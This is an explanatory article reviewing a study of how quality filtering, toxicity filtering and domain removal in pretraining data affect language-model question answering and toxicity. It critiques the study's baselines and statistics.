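# Gregory Yauney and co-authors on quality filtering and domain composition in pretraining data

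## The study and how its experiments were run

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers have to decide which sources to use, how much to take from each, and which documents to remove. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested several of these decisions by pretraining 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the effects of removing web pages that an automatic classifier rates as low in quality and of leaving out whole kinds of text, such as books or code. They also varied the age of the data and the amount of toxic text in it. Longpre and colleagues (2024) published the final version at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference,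 where it won an Outstanding Paper Award.

The paper has eleven authors. Shayne Longpre of MIT led the project, designed the experiments and wrote most of the code. Gregory Yauney, then a doctoral student at Cornell, worked on it as a student researcher at Google Research. He led the evaluation code and the analysis of the quality and toxicity filters, and contributed code for the datasets' descriptive statistics. His doctoral advisor, David Mimno, and Daphne Ippolito of Google Research were the project's two main advisors. Yauney has kept working on how to measure models at the University of Southern California. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found that very small subsets of a benchmark often cannot correctly rank two models of similar ability.

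### Why nobody knew what the choices did

By 2023, developers had settled into data practices with little published evidence to support them. Longpre and colleagues tabulated the pretraining data of 17 well-known models, and the mixtures differed widely. GPT-3's data was 82% web text and 16% books. Half of PaLM's was dialogue, a label that covers forums and social media, and 84% of Galactica's was academic writing. Only two of the 17 models had fully public data. Some developers described how they had processed their text but rarely explained why, or what difference it made.

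Cost is part of the reason. Testing a filter requires pretraining one model with it and another without it, and few developers will pay for the second run once the first looks good enough. So teams copied earlier teams, whose choices might never have been properly tested. Companies also kept some of their findings private.

AI companies have not become more open since then. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), including Longpre, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

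### C4 and the Pile

The team started from two public datasets. One, C4, consists of web pages from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its makers cleaned the snapshot with simple rules, which Dodge, Sap and colleagues describe in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The rules remove lines that have fewer than three words or do not end in a punctuation mark. They also remove pages that have fewer than five sentences or that a language detector gives less than a 99% probability of being English. The remaining text includes news, Wikipedia, patents, scientific papers and a great deal of ordinary web writing. The largest single website in the dataset is Google's patent archive.

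The standard C4 also leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. Longpre and colleagues used the version without this rule, which Dodge and colleagues count at 198 billion tokens, compared with 156 billion for the standard version. The English pages of the snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens before any cleaning. Earlier cleaning had therefore removed six-sevenths of the text before the study applied its own quality filter, so the filter experiments measure the effect of a second cleaning on fairly clean text.

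The Pile is a different sort of collection. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, assembled it from 22 named sources, on the theory that a model trained on many kinds of good text will generalize better than one trained on web pages alone. Longpre and colleagues sorted the 22 sources into nine domains:

| Domain | What it contains | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Filtered web pages | 227 |
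| Code & Math | GitHub, Stack Exchange, mathematics problems | 135 |
| Books | Three book collections, old and recent | 118 |
| PubMed | Biomedical papers and abstracts | 109 |
| Legal | Court opinions and patent backgrounds | 74 |
| OpenWeb | Web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted | 63 |
| Academic | Preprints, philosophy papers, grant abstracts | 60 |
| Social | Subtitles, chat logs, emails, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News | 33 |
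| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | 6 |

The boundaries between domains are rough, as the team acknowledges, since books and web pages contain plenty of academic material. The domains also differ greatly in size. Longpre and colleagues kept these differences because the supply of text is unequal, with only a limited amount available from Wikipedia, for example.

The quality-filter models were trained on C4 and the domain-removal models on the Pile. Each group has its own baseline, so a 2% gain in one group and a 2% loss in the other are measured from different starting points.

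### From dataset to score

Every experiment begins by removing near-duplicates with the method from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The method looks for pairs of documents that share many short word sequences, checks how closely they match, and treats close matches as copies. It flags about 3% of documents in C4, many of them machine-written pages, such as flight advertisements that differ only in city names.

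For the quality experiments, the team then uses a classifier to score each C4 page from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality) and deletes pages that score above a chosen threshold. For the domain experiments, the team deletes one of the nine domains. It pretrains a decoder-only Transformer on the remaining text, the usual type of modern language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it.

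After pretraining, the team finetuned each model, which means training it for a shorter time on examples of one task. For question answering, they finetuned on Natural Questions, a popular dataset, for 50,000 steps, then tested each model on datasets from two existing collections, MRQA and UnifiedQA. Every model was finetuned on the same examples, so any systematic difference between two models should come from their pretraining text.

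The score is F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Longpre and colleagues average it within seven categories:

| Category | Datasets | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 11 | Questions on Wikipedia text, such as SQuAD and HotpotQA |
| Web | 7 | Questions drawn partly from web pages, user logs and news |
| Books | 1 | NarrativeQA, questions about books |
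| BioMed | 4 | School to graduate-level science and medicine |
| Academic | 6 | Exams and general academic material |
| Common Sense | 3 | Everyday physical and social reasoning |
| Contrast Sets | 3 | Existing questions, altered by hand to make them harder |

These categories overlap. Four of the seven Web datasets also count under Wiki, and three of the four BioMed datasets also count under Academic, so when the scores in either pair move together, it is partly because they share datasets. Natural Questions is in both Wiki and Web, so part of those two scores comes from the dataset used to fine-tune the models. The Books score comes from a single dataset, NarrativeQA.

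Finally, Longpre and colleagues compare each model with the one trained on the full dataset. They report relative changes, which are easy to misread as points. For toxicity detection, they also print the raw scores, and the reported changes match these only if they are percentages of the baseline's score. The question-answering figures probably follow the same rule, so a model whose F1 rises from 40 to 41 would appear as +2.5.

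### How much text each model read

When a filter deletes half of a dataset, does the model train on half as much text? The paper's appendix suggests that it does not. It lists one set of training settings for all the large models: batches of 4,096 sequences, 512 tokens in each sequence, and 88,064 training steps. Multiplied together, that is

4,096 × 512 × 88,064 ≈ 185 billion tokens.

The calculation assumes that the batch size of 4,096 counts sequences, as it does in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), from which Longpre and colleagues took their settings. Wang and colleagues trained on 168 billion tokens, similar to the calculated total. If 4,096 were the number of tokens in a batch, the models would have been trained on only 360 million tokens, far too few for their size.

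The table of settings gives one setting for every model, so removing documents appears to reduce the number of unique tokens but not the number of training tokens. A model trained on filtered data would therefore repeat the remaining text more often. Longpre and colleagues stress that quality filtering helped even though it reduced the amount of training data. If this inference from the table is right, the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the baseline, and the experiments compare two ways of using the same number of training tokens.

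The models reread only a modest amount of data. Each trains on 185 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the 198 billion in full C4. The strictest quality filter leaves 46% of C4, or about 90 billion tokens, so a model makes roughly two passes through it. These figures are approximate because Dodge and colleagues counted tokens with a different tokenizer from the one the models used. Lee and colleagues' figures for the standard C4 come to 175 billion tokens, compared with Dodge and colleagues' 156 billion. Scaling up by that ratio gives about 100 billion tokens after the strictest filter, or 1.8 passes.

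Two passes should cost almost nothing. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models, also on C4, and found that up to four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss (the model's error in predicting text) as fresh text would. They fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant they estimate at about 15. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would train the model equally well. With 90 billion unique tokens and slightly more than one repeat, D′ is about 181 billion, within 2% of the 185 billion tokens used in training. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports slightly less favorable results for repetition. Training on Wikipedia text twice raised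 the loss modestly, and heavier repetition raised it much more.

Gao and colleagues' figures imply that the Pile contained around 260 billion tokens before deduplication. Removing Common Crawl, the largest domain, would still leave about 190 billion, enough to train a model without repeating data.

### Limits that apply to every result

Longpre and colleagues pretrained one model per condition. Two models with identical data and settings still end up different, because training starts from random numbers and takes the text in random order, so random variation cannot be separated from the effect of the data with a single run. Estimates of this variation at this scale differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when only the starting numbers changed. In *Metadata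 Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers ran the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times on different text. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while scores on single tests moved by up to 1.7 points. Those three runs shared nine-tenths of their training, so they probably understate the variation. Three full runs of a larger model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gave averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5.

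Averages over many tests look fairly steady, and single tests much less so. That is a reason to trust this study's overall averages more than its results for any one category, and its Books results least. There is a hint of this noise in the paper's appendix, where two tables list different scores, 91.2 and 93.1, for a model trained on unfiltered C4 and tested on the same toxicity-detection test, Social Bias Frames. This 2% difference arose without any filtering, though the cause could be the finetuning or the test setup as easily as pretraining.

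Both datasets are almost entirely English, and Longpre and colleagues expect the choice of data to matter even more for other languages, where good text is scarcer. The filter and domain results also come from models of a single size, which is small by later standards.

The remaining limit is that the question-answering scores all come from finetuned models, whereas most users now simply write a prompt. Longpre and colleagues suspect that prompting would give closely matching results, but they did not test this. The paper that supplied their settings gives some reason for caution. In it, Wang and colleagues compared model designs and found that the best one straight after pretraining was no longer the best after finetuning on many tasks. They varied the model's design rather than its data, so the reversal may not carry over, but it shows that finetuning can change which pretraining choice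 looks best.

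## What happened when low-quality pages were removed from C4

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering raised average question-answering scores by 0.7% to 2.5% at all four thresholds they tried. But scores on some kinds of question barely rose, and scores on one kind fell at every threshold. The classifier measures something narrower than the word "quality" suggests, which helps explain these differences.

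### What the classifier measures

The team reused a classifier that Google had used to filter web pages for two large language models, GLaM and PaLM. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe in *GLaM* how they trained this linear classifier to distinguish text they trusted (Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites) from other web pages.

It is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words on a page but ignores their order. Training gives each word a weight based on whether it is more typical of the trusted text or of other pages. To score a page, the program adds up the weights of its words and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues chose a linear model for its speed, which matters when there are trillions of tokens to score. The method is also crude, because a false article with an encyclopedic vocabulary could score as well as a true one.

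"Quality" here means resemblance to Wikipedia and books. Longpre and colleagues stress that the word refers to the classifier's output, not a human reader's opinion. Low scores mean high quality on their scale, so a lower threshold T deletes more pages. Du and colleagues had instead sampled pages at random, with better odds for better scores, so that some pages rated low-quality got through and the classifier's biases did less harm.

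Longpre and colleagues also scored the domains of the Pile, although the quality-filtered models all trained on C4. Wikipedia scored highest, at about three times the Pile's average, followed by Books and OpenWeb. The high scores for Wikipedia and Books are close to circular, given the classifier's training data. PubMed, Academic and Code scored low, though few people would call biomedical papers bad text. The team warns that developers who filter web text this way may discard useful specialist writing.

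Documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books, for example, scored well on quality but was also the most toxic of the nine domains, with far more profanity and sexual content than average. The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, an automatic service trained on comments from online forums.

Newer classifiers have a similar bias towards encyclopedic style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three recent classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and roughly 5 to 7% of pages passed a common cutoff only after the rewrite. Rewriting may also have tidied some messy pages,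 so part of the increase could reflect real improvement.

### Effects on question answering

The table gives the change in F1 relative to the model trained on all of C4, in percent:

| Filter | C4 kept | Average | Wiki | Web | Books | BioMed | Academic | Common Sense | Contrast Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T=0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +6.1 |
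| T=0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
| T=0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
| T=0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.2 |
| Inverse, T=0.5 | 73% | −3.1 | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | −6.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two models that each kept 73% of C4. The filter at T=0.9 deletes the worst-scoring 27%. The inverse filter deletes everything that scores below 0.5, which is the best-scoring 27% because lower scores are better. The two models shared the middle 47% of the dataset. The model trained on filtered data scored 1.2% above the baseline, and the model trained on inverse-filtered data scored 3.1% below it. Since both filters removed the same amount of text, the difference must come from which pages they removed, or from chance.

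Longpre and colleagues also scored C4 with the Perspective API and deleted the most toxic pages. When they kept 76% of the dataset, question answering fell by 2.0%. They suggest that the loss may come from having less training data, but that seems unlikely, since the quality filter removed slightly more text and scores rose. The models also appear to have trained for equally long, whatever the filter removed. A better explanation may be that toxic documents in C4 are longer than average and score higher on the quality classifier, so a toxicity filter deletes some of what a quality filter keeps. Removing the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity raised the average by 1.7%.

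Chance could explain the small gains at the three stricter thresholds. Longpre and colleagues do not report the baseline's F1, but if it were 40, a 1% change would be 0.4 points, and averages can differ by half a point between runs of the same recipe, as in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. The gap between the two 73% models would be about 1.7 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. All four filtered models beat the baseline, but they share one baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, all four would look better than they are.

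Du and colleagues' own test gives some independent support. They trained two models with 1.9 billion active parameters on the same mixture of sources, but filtered the web pages for only one. That model did better on both language understanding and generation, with the larger gain on generation. Their filter was far more aggressive, cutting about 7 trillion tokens of web text to 143 billion, or 2%. They also started from a rawer web collection than C4, so there was more low-quality text to remove. Their result supports filtering in general but provides little evidence about how strict a second filter on C4 should be.

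The mildest threshold in the table, T=0.975, performed best, so most of the benefit came from removing the worst 9% of pages, and further cuts added nothing. The order of the other three thresholds probably means little.

### Did nearly all tasks improve?

Longpre and colleagues write that quality filters improve performance "across nearly all tasks", with Books as the exception among the question-answering categories. Books is the only exception at T=0.975, but at the three stricter thresholds, performance on Wikipedia questions also falls below the baseline, by 0.3 to 1.2%. These losses are small, but Wikipedia is the largest category. Web questions never gain more than 1%. Only BioMed, Common Sense and Contrast Sets improve by more than 1% at every threshold.

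The averages also depend a little on the method of calculation. A plain mean of the seven categories is +0.2 at T=0.7, compared with the reported +0.7, and +3.3 at T=0.975, compared with the reported +2.5. Longpre and colleagues probably averaged over individual datasets instead. Both methods give positive averages, but those at T=0.7 are close to zero.

The largest gains at T=0.975 are in Academic and BioMed, which surprises the team because the classifier gives academic and biomedical text low scores. They conclude that the quality of a domain does not predict how much filtering will help with questions about it. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two categories overlap heavily, so their gains are partly the same gain counted twice. The Academic gain also drops from 6.4% to slightly below zero when the filter removes another 7% of C4. A swing that large between neighboring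 thresholds looks more like noise than an effect of the data.

The five results for Books, by contrast, are consistent. Scores fall at each threshold, furthest at the strictest, and rise by 2.1% when the inverse filter removes the pages that most resemble Wikipedia and books. One would expect the opposite from a classifier trained to recognize books.

However, the Books score comes only from NarrativeQA, which is not quite a test of books. According to *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), it covers 783 books and 789 film scripts, averaging 62,000 words each. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) explains that people wrote the questions after reading Wikipedia plot summaries, without seeing the books or scripts. The dataset has two versions, in which a model answers from either the summary or the full story.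 Longpre and colleagues do not specify which they used, but it was probably the summaries, because they finetuned with inputs of 512 tokens, far too short for a whole novel. If so, the Books score measures how well a model answers questions about Wikipedia plot summaries. F1 can also penalize a correct answer for its wording, because the answers are free-form sentences or phrases rather than text copied from the passage.

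### Effects on toxicity

Longpre and colleagues tested how the models detect and generate toxic text. For detection, they finetuned each model to recognize offensive or hateful text and averaged the results on four test sets. For generation, they prompted the models without finetuning them, sampled 25 or 50 continuations of each prompt, and used the Perspective API to count the toxic ones. The prompts included toxic and harmless text from the web, as well as text that mentioned gender, race or religion.

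Quality filtering raised toxicity detection by up to 1.8%, at T=0.7. It also raised toxic generation by 7 to 11%. The toxicity filters lowered both. The one that kept 76% of C4 cut toxic generation by 35% and detection by 1.8%.

The increase in toxic generation may be partly an illusion. The unfiltered C4 model has different scores in the appendix's tables for the toxicity filters and the quality filters, and the discrepancy extends to toxic generation. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of the baseline's continuations are toxic in one table and 3.4% in the other. The second figure is the one that Longpre and colleagues compare the quality filters with. Their overall generation score appears to be the average of the relative changes on the three kinds of prompt, so half a point on such a small number matters a lot. The last column below is a recalculation with the other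 baseline:

| Filter | Detection | Toxic generation, as reported | Toxic generation, other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=0.975 | −0.1% | +7.3% | +2.8% |
| T=0.95 | +1.1% | +10.4% | +5.0% |
| T=0.9 | +1.2% | +11.1% | +6.1% |
| T=0.7 | +1.8% | +9.6% | +3.9% |
| Inverse, T=0.5 | −0.9% | +9.7% | +4.4% |

The increase shrinks by about half or more. The remaining increase comes largely from the harmless web prompts. The baseline produces at least one toxic continuation for 41.8% of these prompts in both tables, and the filtered models range from 44.0% to 46.0%.

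A baseline that came out low by chance would also help explain why toxic generation rose about as much when the team removed the best pages as when they removed the worst. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign that a single measure of quality can't capture what matters. They could be right, but if the baseline model happened to produce unusually little toxic text, every other model would look more toxic, no matter which pages had been removed. A second baseline run would help settle the question.

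The gain in detection depends less on which baseline is used. The two baselines differ by 1.6 points on one round of DynaHate, a hate-speech dataset, but an opposite difference on Social Bias Frames nearly cancels this, and their averages over the four tests are 88.9 and 88.8. Switching to the other baseline changes the gain at T=0.7 from 1.8% to 1.6%. In the caption to the full results, Longpre and colleagues write that quality filtering reduces detection. This is probably a mistake, because detection increases at three of the four thresholds and the main text also describes an increase.

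### Why a filter that favors books might not help with books

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) explain how such filters work, which is relevant to the Books result. They use the mathematics of classification to argue against what most people assume, that a quality classifier finds web pages resembling the reference text and that training on those pages is therefore the next best thing to training on the reference text itself.

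Take an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference documents and ordinary web pages. The score it gives a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of the document under the reference text and p_web(x) is its probability under ordinary web text. A score of 1 is best, the reverse of Longpre and colleagues' scale. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) shows that the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose page A has a relative probability of 4 under both kinds of text, and page B has 1 under the reference text and 0.1 under web text. Page A is four times as typical of the reference text as page B, but it scores 0.5 and page B scores 0.91. A page can therefore get a high score by being unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't especially typical of Wikipedia or books.

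Under the same formula, a threshold of T=0.9 in the C4 experiments would delete pages at least nine times as probable under web text as under the reference text, and T=0.975 would delete those at least 39 times as probable. These ratios are only illustrative because a bag-of-words model is far from ideal.

To test the idea, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using several different reference sets. They used a small language model to represent each document as 384 numbers, trained a linear classifier on those numbers, and kept the top-scoring documents, varying the fraction kept. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text, always with enough text that none had to be repeated. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for most reference sets, the models'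 error in predicting the reference text first fell and then rose as the filter tightened. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

They found out why by splitting one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, models became better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring part, which looked most like ordinary web text. Filtering helped with the science questions because the top-scoring part was closer to them in content.

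In another experiment, a model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the reference set. The gap is less striking because the comparison is partly between a strict filter and a loose one. To get a large enough reference set, the team used the top 20% of RedPajama-V2 from an earlier round of filtering, while the filtered text was the top 1% from a second round.

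Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. The C4 results partly fit this conclusion. The mildest filter did best, but removing the best 27% of pages lowered performance by 3.1%, while removing the worst 27% raised it by only 1.2%. In C4, which its makers had already cleaned, keeping good pages seems to have mattered more than removing bad ones.

This explanation makes the fall in the Books score less surprising. A classifier trained on books gives low scores to pages that resemble both books and the ordinary web, which might include informal storytelling or dialogue. A strict filter would delete many of these pages, and a model could get worse at that kind of text even though the classifier was built to favor books. The inverse filter would keep them, which fits the 2.1% gain. But nobody has checked whether this happened in C4, so the cause is still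 unknown. Nait Saada and colleagues used none of the same reference text, worked with smaller models and a different type of classifier, and measured how well models predict the reference text rather than how well they answer questions about it. If NarrativeQA is mostly a test of reading Wikipedia summaries, it's also unclear why losing informal stories would lower the score.

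## What happened when whole domains were removed from the Pile

To find out what each kind of text contributes, Longpre and colleagues pretrained nine models, each on the Pile minus one domain, and compared them with a model trained on the whole Pile. Removing Common Crawl lowered the average question-answering score by 4.8%, and removing Books lowered it by 2.7%. Five of the nine removals changed the average by 0.6% or less.

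The team left the domains at their natural sizes, so some models lost far more text than others. The table gives the change in F1 relative to the full-Pile model, in percent:

| Domain removed | Share of data | Average | Wiki | Web | Books | BioMed | Academic | Common Sense | Contrast Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −3.2 | −6.2 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −8.0 | −5.2 |
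| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −3.5 | −6.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 | −4.4 |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4 | −2.0 | −4.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −5.8 | −2.9 |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 | −0.3 | −3.0 | +3.9 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 | +3.9 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | −2.7 | −2.9 | +3.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −4.4 | +7.2 |
| Code & Math | 19% | −0.1 | −0.5 | −3.1 | +2.9 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −5.8 | +4.4 |
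| Academic | 13% | +0.2 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +4.3 |
| Social | 1% | +0.4 | −0.8 | −3.7 | +2.6 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +3.5 |

The shares for Books and Academic look odd. Books is 118 GB of the Pile's 825 GB, or 14%, but its share here is 7%. Academic is 60 GB, or 7%, but its share here is 13%. Deduplication might explain part of this, or someone may have swapped the two figures. The models are probably labeled correctly, since the one trained without Books also produced less toxic text, as expected after removing the most toxic domain.

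The training settings imply that every model was trained on the same 185 billion tokens. If so, removing a domain also meant training on more text from the others. The model without Common Crawl would have trained on about 1.4 times as much of each remaining domain as the baseline did. Each result therefore compares the usefulness of a domain with that of the text that replaced it, and a score can rise when the replacement is more useful.

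### A baseline that may have been lucky

Every removal lowered the Wiki, Web and Common Sense scores. Even removing Social, about 1% of the data, lowered Web by 3.7% and Common Sense by 3.5%. Removing Legal took out several times as much text but lowered both scores less. It is unclear why a domain as small as Social would matter so much.

It is more likely, though only an inference, that the single baseline run scored high on these questions by chance, which would make all nine other models look worse. The Books column shows the opposite pattern, with eight of the nine removals raising the score, including the removal of Books, so the baseline may have scored low on NarrativeQA by chance.

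One way around this problem is to compare the nine models with one another. The median change on web questions is −3.7%, so the 4.1% loss from removing OpenWeb is ordinary. The losses from removing Common Crawl and Books, both above 6%, are still unusually large. Those two removals also lowered the overall average clearly more than the others did.

### Specialist text and specialist questions

Longpre and colleagues conclude that varied text often helps more than specialist text, even on specialist questions. In their main example, removing the Academic domain raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. They suggest that Common Crawl, OpenWeb and Books cover so many topics that training data without academic papers still contains most of the relevant information.

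This could be right, but the example is a weak test of it. The Academic domain is research writing, while the Academic questions come mostly from school science and reading exams. A mathematics preprint is unlikely to help with an elementary science question, so removing preprints might do no harm even if the web covered none of the same material. Longpre and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the tests need no scientific rigor beyond what Wikipedia and the web offer. Common Crawl is also two to four times the size of Academic, depending on the figures used.

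PubMed is the best counterexample. Removing it lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%, more than the 4.6% drop from removing Common Crawl, which is about twice as large. Most of the loss probably came from BioASQ, the only dataset of specialist biomedical questions in the category. The other three BioMed datasets cover school science and also make up half of the Academic category, where performance fell by only 1.5%. Specialist text therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for questions that required specialist knowledge.

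The other matches between domain and test are less convincing. Longpre and colleagues note that removing Wikipedia hurts performance on Wikipedia questions, but it lowered scores by 1.3%, while removing Legal lowered scores on the same questions by 2.7%. Wikipedia is a tiny part of the Pile, and many of these tests include the passage that contains the answer, so a model may not need to have memorized the encyclopedia.

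### Does variety matter more than size or quality?

Longpre and colleagues go further and describe the heterogeneity of sources as "more important than data quality or size". Size alone doesn't explain the results. Books is smaller than Code & Math, but removing it lowered performance by 2.7%, compared with 0.1% for Code & Math. Quality scores alone don't explain them either. PubMed scores low and OpenWeb high, but removing either lowered performance by about the same amount.

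These experiments don't establish that variety explains the results, because Longpre and colleagues never varied it separately. Doing so would require, for example, training on equal amounts of text drawn from many topics and from few. Common Crawl is varied, but it is also the largest domain, so removing it can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. They name OpenWeb as the domain with the most diverse vocabulary, but removing Books hurt performance more.

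Dividing each loss by the size of the domain gives a different picture:

| Domain | Size (GB) | Loss on the average | Loss per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 118 | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| OpenWeb | 63 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Common Crawl | 227 | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| PubMed | 109 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Legal | 74 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Code & Math | 135 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Removing any of the three domains of general writing lowered scores by almost the same amount per gigabyte. The agreement is partly luck, given the noise, and it disappears if Books really made up only 7% of the data. But it fits the simpler reading that general prose helps more than specialist text on these tests, and that more of it is better. Longpre and colleagues put it differently on their conference poster, writing that "heterogeneity and quantity matter most".

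The low figures also depend on which tests were used. None of the tests involves programming, so the 0.1% loss from removing Code & Math shows only that code did little for general question answering. It does not show how the removal affects a model's ability to write software.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers not to omit any source if they want a model that generalizes widely. Yet removing Social or Academic slightly raised the average. The team lists Code and Academic as exceptions, rather than Social and Academic, although removing Code slightly lowered the average. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiments can't show whether including Social or Academic text helps or hurts. If the baseline scored high by chance, most removals did even less harm than the results suggest. A better argument for the advice is that developers rarely know in advance every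 use of a model, and the PubMed result shows how much an omission can lower performance on a particular task.

### Effects on toxicity

Removing Books cut toxic generation by 6.2%, removing OpenWeb cut it by 5.2%, and removing Common Crawl cut it by 2.1%. These removals also reduced toxicity detection performance the most, by 1.3%, 1.5% and 1.9% respectively. Longpre and colleagues see a trade-off, because the domains that help most with question answering and toxicity detection also make a model produce more toxic text.

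The evidence is better for detection. Removing any one of these three domains made the model worse on all four detection tests, while no other removal changed the average by more than 0.4%. The generation results are less consistent. About two-thirds of the drop from removing Books came from prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for these figures overlap heavily. Removing Common Crawl slightly increased toxic output on harmless web prompts.

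Removing Wikipedia raised toxic generation by 4.2%, mainly on harmless prompts. The model trained without Wikipedia gave at least one toxic continuation for 49.4% of those prompts, compared with 45.4% for the baseline. Wikipedia has about half the profanity of the average Pile document, so some increase makes sense. But the increase is surprisingly large for a domain that makes up 2% of the data, and with one run per model it could easily be chance.

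### Can similarity predict which tasks a model does well?

The PubMed result fits a common assumption that a model does better on tasks that resemble its pretraining data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this assumption directly on existing models in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*.

They began with a case where it ought to hold. They took 1,000 posts from two Stack Exchange forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked a model to tell which forum each post came from. They then machine-translated the posts into other languages, which kept the task the same but made the text less like the mostly English Pile. The model was Pythia-6.9B, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. They measured the distance between two bodies of text with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

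D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of token w in the two texts, and the sum runs over all tokens. Identical distributions give 0, and larger values mean less similar text. English was closest to the Pile and gave the best accuracy, while every other language was much further away. When the team translated only part of each post, accuracy tended to fall as the translated share grew. They found a similar decline on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, at least for languages written in the Latin alphabet.

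The next test compared different tasks. They used about 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of hard problems, and six measures of similarity:

- the KL divergence between frequencies of word pairs
- MAUVE, which compares two datasets as distributions of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning)
- the similarity of each test example to the closest document in the whole pretraining set
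- its average similarity to the closest 1,000 documents
- how badly the model predicts the question's text, called perplexity
- how badly it predicts the correct answer

Searching the whole pretraining set took a lot of computation. C4 has 365 million documents, and comparing one example with all of them took 74 seconds on a distributed system.

The team tested Pythia on the Pile and two models on C4. One was T5 v1.1 XL, trained only on C4, and the other was Flan-T5 XL, a version that Google had trained further on more than 1,800 tasks. The table gives rank correlations between similarity and performance for two of the models, with no worked examples in the prompt. A plus or minus in the second column marks the direction that the assumption predicts:

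| Measure | Predicted | Pythia-6.9B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | − | −0.06 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | +0.26 |
| Closest document | + | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Closest 1,000 documents | + | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the answer | − | +0.44 | −0.21 |

None of the 30 correlations across all models and prompts was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For Pythia, three of the six correlations were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

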